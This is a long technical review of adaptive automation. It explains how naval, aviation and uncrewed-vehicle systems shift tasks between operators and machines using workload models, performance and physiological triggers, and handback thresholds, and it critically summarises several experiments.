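# Adaptive automation that takes over tasks when operator workload spikes

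## Adaptive automation and the terms used to describe it

In adaptive automation, the system itself moves tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. Usually the machine takes over tasks when the person has too much work and returns them when the load falls. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, developed the idea mainly for cockpits, air traffic control and military command posts, where workload can go from low to very high within minutes.

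A warship's sensors detect aircraft and vessels for many miles around, and its command system keeps a record of each one, which naval crews call a track. For every track, an operator in the command centre has to work out what type of craft it is (classification), whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile (identification), how much danger it poses, and whether to engage it with weapons. The operator judges identity from height, speed, manoeuvres and whether the craft keeps to an air or sea lane. These can change, so the operator must keep rechecking tracks. When too many tracks arrive at once, an adaptive system classifies and identifies some of them by itself while the operator deals with the rest. It returns them to the operator when traffic thins out.

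In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski studied workload by giving eighteen university students a simplified naval command task. The students had to handle every track within 38 nautical miles of their ship. The three scenarios had 9 tracks with 1 behaving in a hostile way, 19 with 7, and 34 with 16. Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from one to five, and the ratings rose significantly with each heavier scenario. The researchers increased the total number of tracks and the number of hostile ones together, so the experiment cannot show which contributed more.

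### Task load, workload and awareness

The scenarios differed in task load, the work a situation imposes, such as the number of objects to assess. The ratings recorded workload, the share of the operator's mental capacity that this work uses. Training and skill increase a person's capacity and fatigue reduces it, so the same 19 tracks may be manageable for one operator but overload another, or overload the same operator six hours later. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) concluded that setting automation to suit the demands on an average pilot wastes the skill of a better one, who still has spare capacity when the automation takes over.

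Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The definition comes from the psychologist Mica Endsley, and *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, uses her 1988 version. On the warship, it would mean noticing a track, recognising its descent as the start of an attack, and predicting when it will come within range.

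The level of automation is how much the machine does alone. De Greef and Arciszewski use four levels. At the first and lowest, the machine forms its own view of each track, which the operator can look up as advice. At the second, it alerts the operator wherever its view differs from theirs. At the third, it acts on its own view but announces the action to the operator, who can veto it. At the fourth, it acts without telling anyone. Scales are becoming finer, and *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) names eight levels for uncrewed naval boats, from a human working unaided to "mission delegation", where the human sets a goal and then can neither follow the mission nor interfere with it.

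They also label each level by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. These labels can mislead because in their scheme "out of the loop" is a role that designers assign, whereas in the older human factors literature it means that an operator has lost awareness or skill because the machine has been doing the task. An operator assigned to be "on the loop", with the power to veto, can still be out of the loop in the older sense, which is the one that matters for judging a takeover.

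### Too much work and too little

Overload harms performance. When demands exceed an operator's capacity, tasks wait, and people drop or rush the ones that seem minor. Interference makes this worse because two tasks that use the same mental resource, such as two that require reading a map, disrupt each other more than a visual task and a spoken one do.

The danger of underload is less intuitive. An operator with little to do becomes less attentive and stops updating their mental picture of the situation, and de Greef and Arciszewski consider the results potentially as disastrous as those of overload. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 1988 explanation by McDaniel, an engineer writing about fighter aircraft. A pilot who continuously watches an automated function can step in about one second after it fails. A pilot attending to something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, work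 out what has failed, reassess the situation and choose a response. Some aircraft would be lost in that time, so the pilot has to keep watching the automation, which then frees none of his attention.

Early experiments disagreed about whether people notice and remember less when a machine does the task. Wickens and Kessel found in 1981 that people who steered a tracking task by hand noticed a sudden change in its behaviour faster than people who watched a machine steer. In a helicopter simulator, pilots using an automatic altitude hold reacted more slowly to unexpected events while hovering. But Fuld, Liu and Wickens found that people checking the assignment of customers to queues caught more errors when they believed a computer was making the assignments. They were actually watching a replay of their own earlier choices, which may have helped them. Kibbe and Wilson compared manual and automated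 operation of a simulated electronic warfare display and found no difference in how much people remembered. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the deficit might occur only in continuous tracking tasks. Judging tracks on a warship is more like sorting customers into queues than steering, so the early evidence for a naval version of the problem was weaker than the general warnings suggest. Wickens later softened his position. In Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, he cites a 2010 analysis in which more automation improved routine performance without necessarily worsening the response to failures, and he suggests that good displays and training may account for the difference.

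### The control loop

De Greef and Arciszewski explain adaptive automation by analogy with control engineering. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, so a good engine controller adjusts its own settings during the flight to hold the same speed. In adaptive automation, the slowly changing quantity is the operator's state, and the adjustable setting is the division of work. The system cycles through measuring, estimating, comparing, taking over tasks and handing them back.

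The brain-based system that Bailey and colleagues used, which Pope, Bogart and Bartolome had developed in 1995, makes the steps concrete. Electrodes at four places on the scalp measure electrical activity. Software then estimates how engaged the person is by comparing the power of that activity in three frequency bands:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

A higher figure indicates a more engaged person. The software computes the figure over the latest 20 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. One version of the system compares it with a baseline taken from the same person and switches a tracking task between manual and automatic control when the figure departs from that baseline.

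Each step involves a design choice. The workload estimate has to be sensitive, so that it changes when workload changes, and it should also be diagnostic, showing which mental resource is under strain. A pilot overloaded with visual information may still handle spoken messages well, so a measure that doesn't distinguish visual from auditory load may trigger help the pilot doesn't need. The threshold may be fixed or may shift with recent workload.

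In a takeover, the machine assumes a task the human was doing. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, distinguishes moving a whole task to the machine, moving part of it, and changing the task so that it takes the pilot less effort, for instance by replacing a manual control with a voice command. A takeover is forced if the system imposes it and voluntary if the operator accepts it. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted pilots to consent to every takeover unless delay would have immediate, dire consequences. Some designers go further and let the operator alone decide when tasks move, which makes the automation adaptable instead of adaptive.

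Handback, the return of a task from machine to human, is the easiest step to neglect. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that after a long period of automation, people need time to rebuild the mental routine for handling several tasks at once, so their performance may dip just after they regain control. Very rapid switching might be no better, because the routine would never form properly. Neither idea had been tested as of 1992.

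### Five families of trigger

The trigger is the measurement and threshold that cause tasks to move between the operator and the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues described four triggering methods in 1992 and suggested hybrids of them. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists hybrids as a fifth method, and this list of five has become standard.

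A critical-event trigger moves tasks when a specified event occurs, such as the detection of a missile site within a dangerous distance. Designers can tie it closely to military doctrine, and it needs no measurements of the operator. Without those measurements, however, it operates whether or not the operator is coping, and it covers only events its designers foresaw.

A performance trigger is based on how well the operator is doing, such as the speed or accuracy of their responses. It adjusts to the individual, but it may take tens of seconds or even many minutes to detect a decline. Laboratories often measure performance with an extra task, which would add to the operator's workload in the field.

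Physiological triggers use signals from the brain, heart or eyes. These signals supply data continuously, even when an operator is thinking hard and pressing no buttons, but they can also show strain in someone who is succeeding through extra effort. De Greef and Arciszewski object that the signals come late because the body reacts only after workload has risen, while Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect them to allow faster switching than performance measures do. Both views can be right, because a signal can lag behind the rise in workload and still arrive before the operator makes mistakes.

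A modelling trigger uses software to calculate how loaded or effective an operator is expected to be, given the tasks at hand. Designers can prepare the model in advance and use it to trigger automation before performance falls. However, its accuracy depends on the theory behind it, and a simple version ignores differences between operators.

Hybrids combine these methods so that one measurement can resolve the ambiguity of another, but they make the system more complicated and require a rule for conflicting measurements. In *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx used a hybrid to control the switching when they tried adaptive automation on a realistic naval task.

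### Where the idea came from

In the years after the Second World War, human factors specialists divided work between people and machines once, when a system was designed. The best-known guide was Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. Parasuraman and colleagues complained that, in practice, manufacturers automated whatever the technology allowed. By the 1980s the problems were visible in airliners. Pilots had become monitors, a role that suits people badly. Some lost track of what the automation was doing, and some flew by hand because they feared losing the skill. Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy" for automation that adds work when the crew is busiest. For example, if air traffic control changes the runway late in a descent, the crew must reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes before landing.

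Researchers hoped adaptive automation would keep the help and avoid these side effects. Pilots would do a task themselves at moderate workload, which would keep them practised and aware, and hand it to the machine only when workload peaked. William Rouse had raised the possibility in the 1970s and recalled that pilots' comments ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". In 1988 he named it adaptive aiding and defined it as aid that operates only when human performance needs support to meet operational requirements. Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell approached it from physiology and computing. With a colleague they proposed in 1985 that bodily signals could guide how tasks are shared, and in 1988 they modelled workload as a product of the person's perceived distance from the goal, the time needed to reach it, and the effort required in the time available.

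The US Navy's cockpit programme set out to collect the data that adaptive automation lacked. Hancock and colleagues date its start to 1980, which looks like a mistake, since Morrison's report of May 1993 covers the programme's third and fourth years. The programme studied workload, awareness, the length of automation cycles and who should control the switch between manual and automatic operation. Morrison and two co-authors also charted which combinations of trigger and takeover seemed to help, and marked where evidence was missing.

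Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) judged that most adaptive systems had remained experimental because the user's state of mind is hard to perceive and interpret.

### Surges that an enemy causes

Much of this reasoning grew out of civil aviation, where workload surges come from weather, traffic or a late change of runway, and nobody intends them. In war, an attacker can choose when the tracks arrive, how many there are and what they look like, and can mix in decoys and false signals. Parasuraman and colleagues touched on this in 1992, in a passage about the limits of modelling. They wrote that an adversary will use deception, new technology and anything else available to make the environment unpredictable, and cited Barrett and Donnell's argument that human reasoning then works better than rule-based software.

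They did not connect the point to the trigger, but it raises a problem there. A rising track count, a slowing operator and a racing heart look the same whether the cause is a busy shipping lane or a planned deception, and this kind of adaptive system would respond to both by moving judgements from the person to the machine. An enemy who knew this could use a flood of objects to cause that shift, then show the machine a false picture that it accepts. But a person trying to judge thirty-four tracks at once is easy to deceive too, so the strength of the objection depends on whether the overloaded operator or the machine makes fewer mistakes about deceptive tracks during a surge.

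## Models that predict overload and set the switching point

A modelling trigger predicts the operator's workload from a list of tasks. De Greef and Arciszewski took their method from a model of cognitive task load that Neerincx published in 2003. The model has three factors. Time occupied is the share of the available time that a person's tasks fill, and planners usually try to keep it below 70 to 80 percent. The level of information processing is how hard the thinking is. Practised actions load people least, and problems they must reason through from knowledge load them most. Task-set switches occur when a person changes from one kind of work to another and needs time and effort to reorient.

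Neerincx draws the three factors as the axes of a cube, so any mixture of tasks is a point inside it. Overload lies in the corner where all three are high, underload lies in the opposite corner, and the acceptable region is between them. An operator who is busy 75 percent of the time with routine checks may therefore be comfortable, while one who is equally busy with ambiguous cases and constant interruptions is not.

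On a warship, the command system already holds the counts that the model needs. De Greef and Arciszewski use the total number of tracks to estimate time occupied. The numbers of objects and tasks indicate how much switching the operator must do, and moving from one track to the next within the same task probably takes less effort than moving from classifying tracks to engaging one with weapons. The model estimates difficulty from the number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks. Operators return to unknown tracks repeatedly because they have little information about them. Hostile tracks take effort because the operator must judge their intent, and in current operations many tracks with that label never attack.

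Their software also separates "pending" tracks, which the operator has not yet looked at, from "unknown" tracks. Many pending tracks mean the operator lacks time, while many unknown tracks mean data is missing. A takeover helps much less with missing data, since the machine usually has the same sensor readings as the operator.

### From a ceiling to a number of tracks

Suppose, for illustration, that each track needs 2 seconds of attention every minute. With 9, 19 and 34 tracks, the numbers in the student experiment, the operator needs 18, 38 and 68 seconds in each minute, or 30, 63 and 113 percent of the time available. In the heaviest scenario, some tracks therefore go unchecked. A ceiling of 80 percent allows 48 seconds, enough for 24 tracks, so the machine takes 10 of the 34. With a ceiling of 70 percent, the operator keeps 21 and the machine takes 13.

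This calculation is weak because it assumes that every track takes the same time. Suppose instead that a routine track needs 1.5 seconds a minute and an ambiguous one needs 4 (again, illustrative figures). Twenty-four routine tracks then fill 60 percent of the operator's time. If eight of them become ambiguous, the figure rises to 93 percent, above the 80 percent ceiling, although no new track has appeared. To get back to the ceiling, the system must remove 8 seconds of work a minute, which it can do by taking over two ambiguous tracks or six routine ones.

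De Greef and Arciszewski hold that, in a general overload, the machine should take the work whose loss least harms the operator's situation awareness. That suggests taking the six routine tracks, even though taking the two ambiguous ones would reduce the load faster.

### When tasks interfere

Adding up task times treats tasks as if the operator did them one after another. Multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed, covers tasks that overlap and compete for the same mental resources. A conflict matrix gives a value for the interference between each pair of resources, such as seeing and hearing.

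Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, put such a matrix into a simulation of an operator who supervises an unmanned ground vehicle. The operator watches a map for icons that appear, move or vanish, and at the same time watches the vehicle's camera view for armed people. Rusnock fitted the simulated operator's response times to data from an earlier study with 150 participants. The model gives every task a demand score on each of seven channels (visual, auditory, cognitive, fine movement, gross movement, speech and touch) and then computes:

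total workload = sum of all demands + conflict within channels + conflict between channels

conflict within a channel = demand on that channel × (number of tasks using it − 1) × conflict value

conflict between two channels = combined demand on both × conflict value for that pair

Take two tasks with demands of 5 and 4, and suppose that the conflict value is 0.8 for two visual tasks and 0.4 for a visual task paired with an auditory one. If both tasks are visual, the total is 9 + 9 × 1 × 0.8 = 16.2. If one is visual and the other auditory, it is 9 + 9 × 0.4 = 12.6. The raw demand is 9 in both cases. (These values are illustrative too.)

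The conflict terms produced spikes that Rusnock considered unrealistically high, so she added a rule that the simulated operator does tasks one at a time whenever the total passes 80. With this rule, the model's predictions correlated at 0.927 with participants' own workload ratings, compared with 0.929 without the conflict terms. The matrix is well grounded in theory, but here it did not bring the predictions closer to participants' ratings.

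Individual predictions can also be far off even when the correlation is high. Participants gave almost the same average rating to only watching the map when changes came fast (3.26) as to doing both tasks when changes came slowly (3.27). The model's scores for these two conditions were 7.70 and 13.47. A system with a takeover threshold between those scores would have taken over in the second condition but not the first.

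### A controller that runs on a model

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has built a controller of this kind. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, describe a desktop simulation in which a pilot does four subtasks at once: responding to warning lights, retuning a radio on command, holding a drifting circle on a target and keeping two fuel tanks near a set level. The researchers used IMPRINT, a US Army program that calculates how much simultaneous tasks interfere, to score all 192 combinations of subtasks. During a session, the controller looks up the current combination's score, so it needs no sensors on the pilot's body.

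In one version of the display, a panel shows the workload score for the last 10 seconds and a projection for the next 5. When the score crosses an upper line, the controller picks the subtask whose removal would reduce workload the most. Depending on the version, it either automates that subtask at once or suggests that the pilot do so. When the score falls below a lower line, the controller returns a subtask or suggests that the pilot take one back. The laboratory built the two versions to compare forced with voluntary takeovers, using 24 Army aviators.

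The projection works because the simulation runs from a scenario file that lists the coming events, which an aircraft in flight does not have. Vogl and colleagues call their system "pseudo-adaptive" and use the model as a stand-in for physiological monitoring, which they consider too noisy at present to control automation.

Choosing which subtask to automate only by how much it relieves the operator also ignores how well the machine will do it. In this simulation, the researchers set the automation to score about 80 percent on three subtasks and 85 percent on tracking, similar to a novice or slightly better. In a laboratory, a wrong radio setting lowers the score. If a warship's system used the same rule, it would tend to take over the ambiguous tracks first because they absorb the most attention, and the machine may be most likely to misjudge those tracks.

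### Why handback needs a lower threshold

A takeover lowers the load that triggered it. Suppose the system has taken 10 of the 34 tracks in the earlier example, leaving the operator with 24 tracks at exactly 80 percent. If the handback threshold is also 80 percent, then when one aircraft flies out of range, the operator's load falls to 23 tracks and 77 percent, and the system returns the ten. The operator now has 33 tracks and a load of 110 percent, so the system takes ten away again. Control would switch back and forth for as long as traffic stayed near that level.

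To prevent this, the handback threshold must be lower than the takeover threshold by at least the load that the returned work adds:

handback threshold ≤ takeover threshold − load of the returned work

Ten tracks add 33 percentage points to the operator's load, so the system should return them as a block only when the load has fallen to 47 percent, or 14 tracks. If it returns tracks one at a time, each adds about 3 points, and the threshold can be as high as 77 percent. At that threshold, however, a single new arrival after a return would trigger another takeover. If traffic normally varies by three tracks from minute to minute, the designer needs to leave room for those too, which lowers the threshold to 67 percent, or 20 tracks.

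A trigger that counts every track in the area, no matter who is handling it, avoids part of the problem because a takeover does not change the count. It still switches back and forth when traffic hovers around the threshold. Triggers based on the operator's performance, bodily signals or modelled load need the full gap because those measures all change when the machine takes over work.

Rusnock lists other remedies. The system can check the load less often, though it then responds more slowly. It can keep a task for a minimum time, or wait until the load has stayed low for a while before handing the task back. Clamann, Wright and Kaber used two thresholds in a 2002 experiment. Automation started when performance fell one standard deviation below a preset average and stopped when it rose one standard deviation above that average.

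Rapid switching may also harm performance directly. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reviews experiments on this with mixed results. In 1991, Parasuraman and three co-authors found that short cycles of automation had both good and bad effects on manual performance and on monitoring for automation failures. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Glenn and colleagues found no such harm in a flight management task. The safest reading is that fast cycling hurts some tasks, and a designer who doesn't know which ones should leave a wide gap.

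### Trading workload against awareness in simulation

Rusnock used her simulated operator to test different thresholds. The machine could take over the map task, because deciding whether an icon has appeared, moved or vanished depends on a single feature. She left the search for armed people to the human, because it requires weighing uniforms, weapons and other details. She ran each design ten times.

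She first used the same threshold for takeover and handback and tried values from 10 to 40. Average workload barely changed within the ranges 10 to 24 and 25 to 40, but there was a jump between 24 and 25. The simulated operator can probably be doing only a limited number of task combinations, each with its own score, so moving the threshold changes nothing until it passes the score of a common combination. Real workload is unlikely to come in such steps, so the value of 24 is of little use for other systems.

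She then fixed the takeover threshold at 24 and varied the handback rule, either by lowering the handback threshold or by making the machine keep the task for a set time before checking whether to return it. The table gives average predicted workload for two of the conditions, both with the map changing at a medium rate.

| Switching rule | Medium rate of armed people | High rate of armed people |
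|---|---|---|
| No automation | 14.27 | 20.55 |
| Takeover and handback at 25 | 13.72 | 18.75 |
| Takeover and handback at 24 | 11.74 | 16.63 |
| Takeover at 24, handback at 10 | 11.53 | 15.99 |
| Takeover at 24, handback at 5 | 9.71 | 13.06 |
| Takeover at 24, machine keeps task for 5 seconds at a time | 6.83 | 11.68 |
| Takeover at 24, machine keeps task for 30 seconds at a time | 4.98 | 10.47 |

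Fixed holding times cut workload more than lower handback thresholds did, and most of the reduction came within the first 10 seconds. Rusnock's target was a workload between 1.5 and 7.5, the range where participants had performed best. Holding times of 5 seconds or more met this target in every condition except the one with the most armed people, five of the six. In that condition, the automation took over the map task but the extra work came from the camera view, which limited how much the automation could help.

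Awareness fell along with workload. Rusnock measured it by the share of map changes the operator identified and the share of time spent watching the map. When the rate of map changes varied, the correlation between workload and changes identified was between 0.80 and 0.92. She concluded that fixed times suit a designer who mainly wants to reduce workload, while handback thresholds preserve awareness better.

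The size of that trade-off is hard to interpret because both measures exclude what happens while the machine handles the map, so they fall almost automatically when it handles the map for longer. The simulated operator also has no memory and cannot lose track of a situation, so the result shows only how much less the operator would look at the map. That looking less means understanding less is a plausible assumption. The exception to the trade-off was at the highest rate of map changes, where workload and time spent watching the map were unrelated (a correlation of −0.04).

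### Who should decide when seconds remain

Workload thresholds deal with general overload. De Greef and Arciszewski use a separate trigger for an operator who has time to spare but misses one urgent case, through distraction or because a track seemed harmless. The trigger is based on the time left to act, which at sea usually translates into distance. The machine steps in if a track is still unidentified when it crosses a set range, or if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance.

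Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, asked when a machine should make the final decision in such a case. His example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the plane is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and act. Inagaki's model accounts for false alerts from the sensor, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for the different losses that wrong or late decisions can cause. It calculates the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, for each way of assigning the decision.

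Neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide whether to abort a takeoff. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. Inagaki also showed that pilots could keep the decision at every speed only if the display told them "Go" or "Abort" instead of reporting an engine failure that they had to interpret. In an experiment with Takae and Moray, however, the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), Inagaki had similarly argued against always insisting on human control of large industrial systems.

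The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later model of car braking, by Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. The road is either unsafe (U), because the car ahead is braking hard, or safe (S). The driver is either acting (A) or not acting (NA). Quotation marks show what the computer has judged, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises an unsafe road. If the road is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the probability of preventing an accident is:

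with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)

with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning because it does not depend on the driver's response. But if the road is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, either system intervenes wrongly with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). Unnecessary braking is worse than an unnecessary warning because another car may hit the vehicle from behind.

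Suppose the computer recognises 95 percent of unsafe roads and 99 percent of inactive drivers, and 60 percent of drivers respond to a warning. Automatic braking then prevents 94 percent of accidents, and a warning 56 percent. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

Inagaki and Sheridan stop at the probabilities, but attaching costs to them, as the take-off model does, gives a rule for choosing. Let p be the probability that the road is unsafe while the driver is inactive, and r the probability that the driver responds to a warning. Automatic braking is the better choice when:

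p × P("U"|U) × (1 − r) × cost of an accident > (1 − p) × P("U"|S) × extra cost of false braking over a false warning

If one such situation in a thousand is unsafe and the computer wrongly judges 1 percent of safe roads to be unsafe, braking is better as long as the harm from an accident is more than about 26 times the added harm from braking needlessly. If the computer misjudges 50 percent of safe roads, the ratio must be about 1,300. The case for machine authority depends heavily on how often the machine raises a false alarm. At sea, a false intervention could mean firing on a civilian aircraft.

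As time runs out, however, fewer people can respond to a warning, r falls towards zero, and the case for letting the machine act grows stronger. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a compromise in which the steering wheel stiffens when a driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car, but the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to act, but were reluctant to let the car block something they wanted to do. The computer never made a mistake in those experiments, so they don't show how drivers would respond to one that did.

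### What a ranking is worth

Models of this kind are useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them, and the results can be surprising. Rusnock simulated three ways of making an operator's job easier: answering by keyboard, by voice and by touchscreen. Only the touchscreen consistently lowered workload. With the other two, the simulated operator used the time saved to respond to more events.

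The ranking of automation designs depends on whether the designer wants to minimize completion time or workload. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear power plant. Operators finished fastest on average when the computer gave them a limited time to object before acting. Their workload was lowest when the computer acted and then informed them.

Models also describe a typical operator. *Workload-Adaptive Human Interface to Aid Robust Decision Making in Human-System Interface* (Miller, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) describes an Air Force Institute of Technology project meant to correct for this. The planned system estimates workload from the tasks ahead, then adjusts the estimate using signals from the operator's body.

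None of these adjustments accounts for an enemy. In Rusnock's simulation, events arrive at rates she set in advance, and in the Army's they come from a script. Inagaki's models treat the sensor's error rates as fixed and assume that the computer's errors about the situation are independent of its errors about the person. An attacker can change all of these conditions at once. In the illustrative example with 24 tracks, eight aircraft that merely flew strangely were enough to cross the takeover threshold. None of these models includes an opponent who knows the threshold and chooses when objects arrive and how they appear, which a simulation would need to test a switching rule against an attack.

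## Laboratory experiments that switch on operator performance

A performance trigger scores the person at the console and moves a task when the score crosses a threshold, whereas a workload model describes a typical operator. The scored task may be a primary task, which is part of the job, such as identifying targets, or a secondary task added to use up spare attention, such as watching a gauge. People tend to neglect the secondary task first when the main job becomes demanding, so a falling score on it suggests that they have little capacity left. The designer must also choose how long to collect scores, what counts as a poor score, and whether the machine should take over the scored task or a different one.

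Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy introduced performance-based switching in 1996 and used it to return work to operators. People monitored an automated engine display for ten minutes, and those who fell short of a set standard then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. This improved their monitoring once the automation resumed. Later experiments mostly used performance-based switching to take work away from operators.

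### One person supervising two vehicles

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions in which one person supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. Participants had six seconds to label each target the aircraft found as enemy or unknown. When the ground vehicle stopped, they looked at its camera view and told it to continue or take another route. They also acknowledged radio messages that used their call sign, answered questions, such as whether a given sector contained enemy troops, and pressed the space bar whenever an icon on the map changed position.

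The trigger was how many of these icon changes a person spotted. People often miss a change on a display when something else flashes or occupies them, so the researchers treated change detection as a running measure of situation awareness. They first tested 16 young adults without automation to check that the measure responded to the demands of the mission. Participants spotted 35 percent of the changes that occurred while they were dealing with the aircraft's targets, but only 13 percent of those that occurred while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing. The 35 percent was an average of 42 percent with 10 targets and 28 percent with 20.

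Another 16 people, aged 18 to 28, took part in the main experiment and flew 12 missions each. In some missions they had no automation. In the "static" missions, target recognition software came on halfway through for everyone. In the adaptive missions, the same software came on halfway through only if the person had spotted fewer than half of the first four icon changes. A message announced it, and it stayed on until the end, so the experiment did not test handing the task back to the person. The table shows results for the second half of each mission, except for workload, which participants rated from 0 to 100 at the end.

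| Measure | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes spotted | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The automation had a large effect. Parasuraman and colleagues give no effect sizes, but their test statistic for icon changes (F = 31.3, with 2 and 30 degrees of freedom) implies a partial eta squared of about 0.68, so about two thirds of the variation, after removing stable differences between people, was associated with the type of automation. Adaptive automation added a further 15 percentage points over static automation, a gain of about a third. The paper's results section gives this gain as 54 percent, which does not match the averages. On the situation questions, the difference between adaptive and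 static automation was not statistically significant.

The trigger can explain little of that further gain. When the radio task was hard, every participant fell below the threshold, so the software came on for all of them, at the same point and with the same announcement as in the static missions. When the radio task was easy, it stayed off for three people in the first round of missions and for one in the second. The two conditions therefore differed in only 4 of 64 missions. Even if people had gone from spotting no changes to spotting all of them in those four missions, the average would have risen by about 6 points, not 15. The researchers also got the same statistical results when they left these people out, so missions with identical help still produced different scores. Chance could be the reason, though a difference that large would occur by chance alone less than 2 percent of the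 time.

Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the trigger evened out performance. In the easier missions, the 13 people who fell below the threshold caught up with the three who did not. Some catching up would happen anyway, because a score based on four events is partly luck. Someone who notices half of all changes will miss at least three out of four, and so fall below the threshold, 31 percent of the time. Someone who notices only a quarter will avoid falling below it 26 percent of the time.

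The experiment is good evidence that having software take over target recognition helped people with their remaining tasks. It cannot show whether the targets were still identified correctly, because the researchers do not state how reliable the software was and analysed target identification only for the first half of each mission, before the software took it over.

### A gauge as the trigger

Kaber and Riley used a true secondary task in a study published in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., 1999). On one screen, students eliminated coloured squares before the squares collided or reached the centre of a radar-like display. On another, they corrected a pointer whenever it strayed outside the acceptable part of a gauge. When the share of deviations they caught fell more than 20 percent below their baseline, a message told them to switch the squares task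 to automation. When the share returned to baseline, another message told them to go back to manual control.

The researchers recruited ten students, used four to set the 20 percent criterion and tested the other six. Some had to obey the messages, while others could treat them as suggestions. Both groups eliminated more squares with automation than by hand. But no group worked with constant automation or with none, so the study cannot show that switching was better than either.

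Kaber and Riley's experiment shows how a trigger can distort the workload measurement it depends on. The messages appeared on the gauge screen, and Kaber and Riley suggest that the students who had to obey them watched that screen more closely and so caught more deviations. The students' gauge scores, which were meant to measure workload, may have risen partly for that reason.

### Which part of a task to automate

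In 2002, Clamann, Wright and Kaber compared adaptive automation of different stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action. A 2005 study by Kaber, Wright, Prinzel and Clamann continued this work with simulated air traffic control. According to Miller's *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (2013), operators made better use of adaptive automation when it took over actions than when it took over cognitive decisions. This is discouraging for the naval case, where the machine would take over two kinds of judgement, classification and identification.

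Automating a judgement also exposes the operator to the machine's mistakes. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes an experiment in which Rovira and colleagues (2007) asked people to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. Some received an aid that only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others received recommendations as a ranked list, the three best options or the single best one. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, and the single best option helped most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. The harm was greater when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent, probably because people had less reason to check the more reliable aid.

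### The Air Force experiments

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which researchers scored operators on several tasks at once. Each operator supervised several simulated aircraft while counting green diamonds on images, clicking on red aircraft that appeared on a map, responding to warning lights, assigning new targets to aircraft and approving new routes. Only the image task's level of automation varied. At the lowest level, the operator chose from eight possible counts. At the middle level, the software highlighted one of them. At the highest, it offered a single answer and accepted it if the operator did not respond within 20 seconds.

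Miller describes one version in her thesis on these triggers. Each task has an expected completion time, such as 10 to 13 seconds for an image. A slower response adds one to a running tally, and a faster one subtracts one. The tally starts at 2 and returns to 2 after each change in automation. The automation rises one level when the tally reaches 5 and falls one level when it reaches 0.

In the first experiment, which Calhoun, Ward and Ruff published in 2011, people did better on the image task and on other tasks when the automation level adapted than when it stayed constant, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the level rose more often than it fell, which kept people at high automation, where they were more likely to become complacent. In a second experiment, the researchers made it easier for the level to fall. People then spent more time at lower levels and still worked faster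 and more accurately on the images than people with a constant level.

The comparison with constant automation does not show why the adaptive version helped. Any change of level, whatever caused it, might have renewed people's attention. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this with 24 participants in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other, at a frequency taken from an earlier experiment. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. However, with so few people, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and the performance group also had significantly more changes of level. The researchers recommended a "yoked" design, in which each person in the timed group receives exactly the switches that a partner's performance produced.

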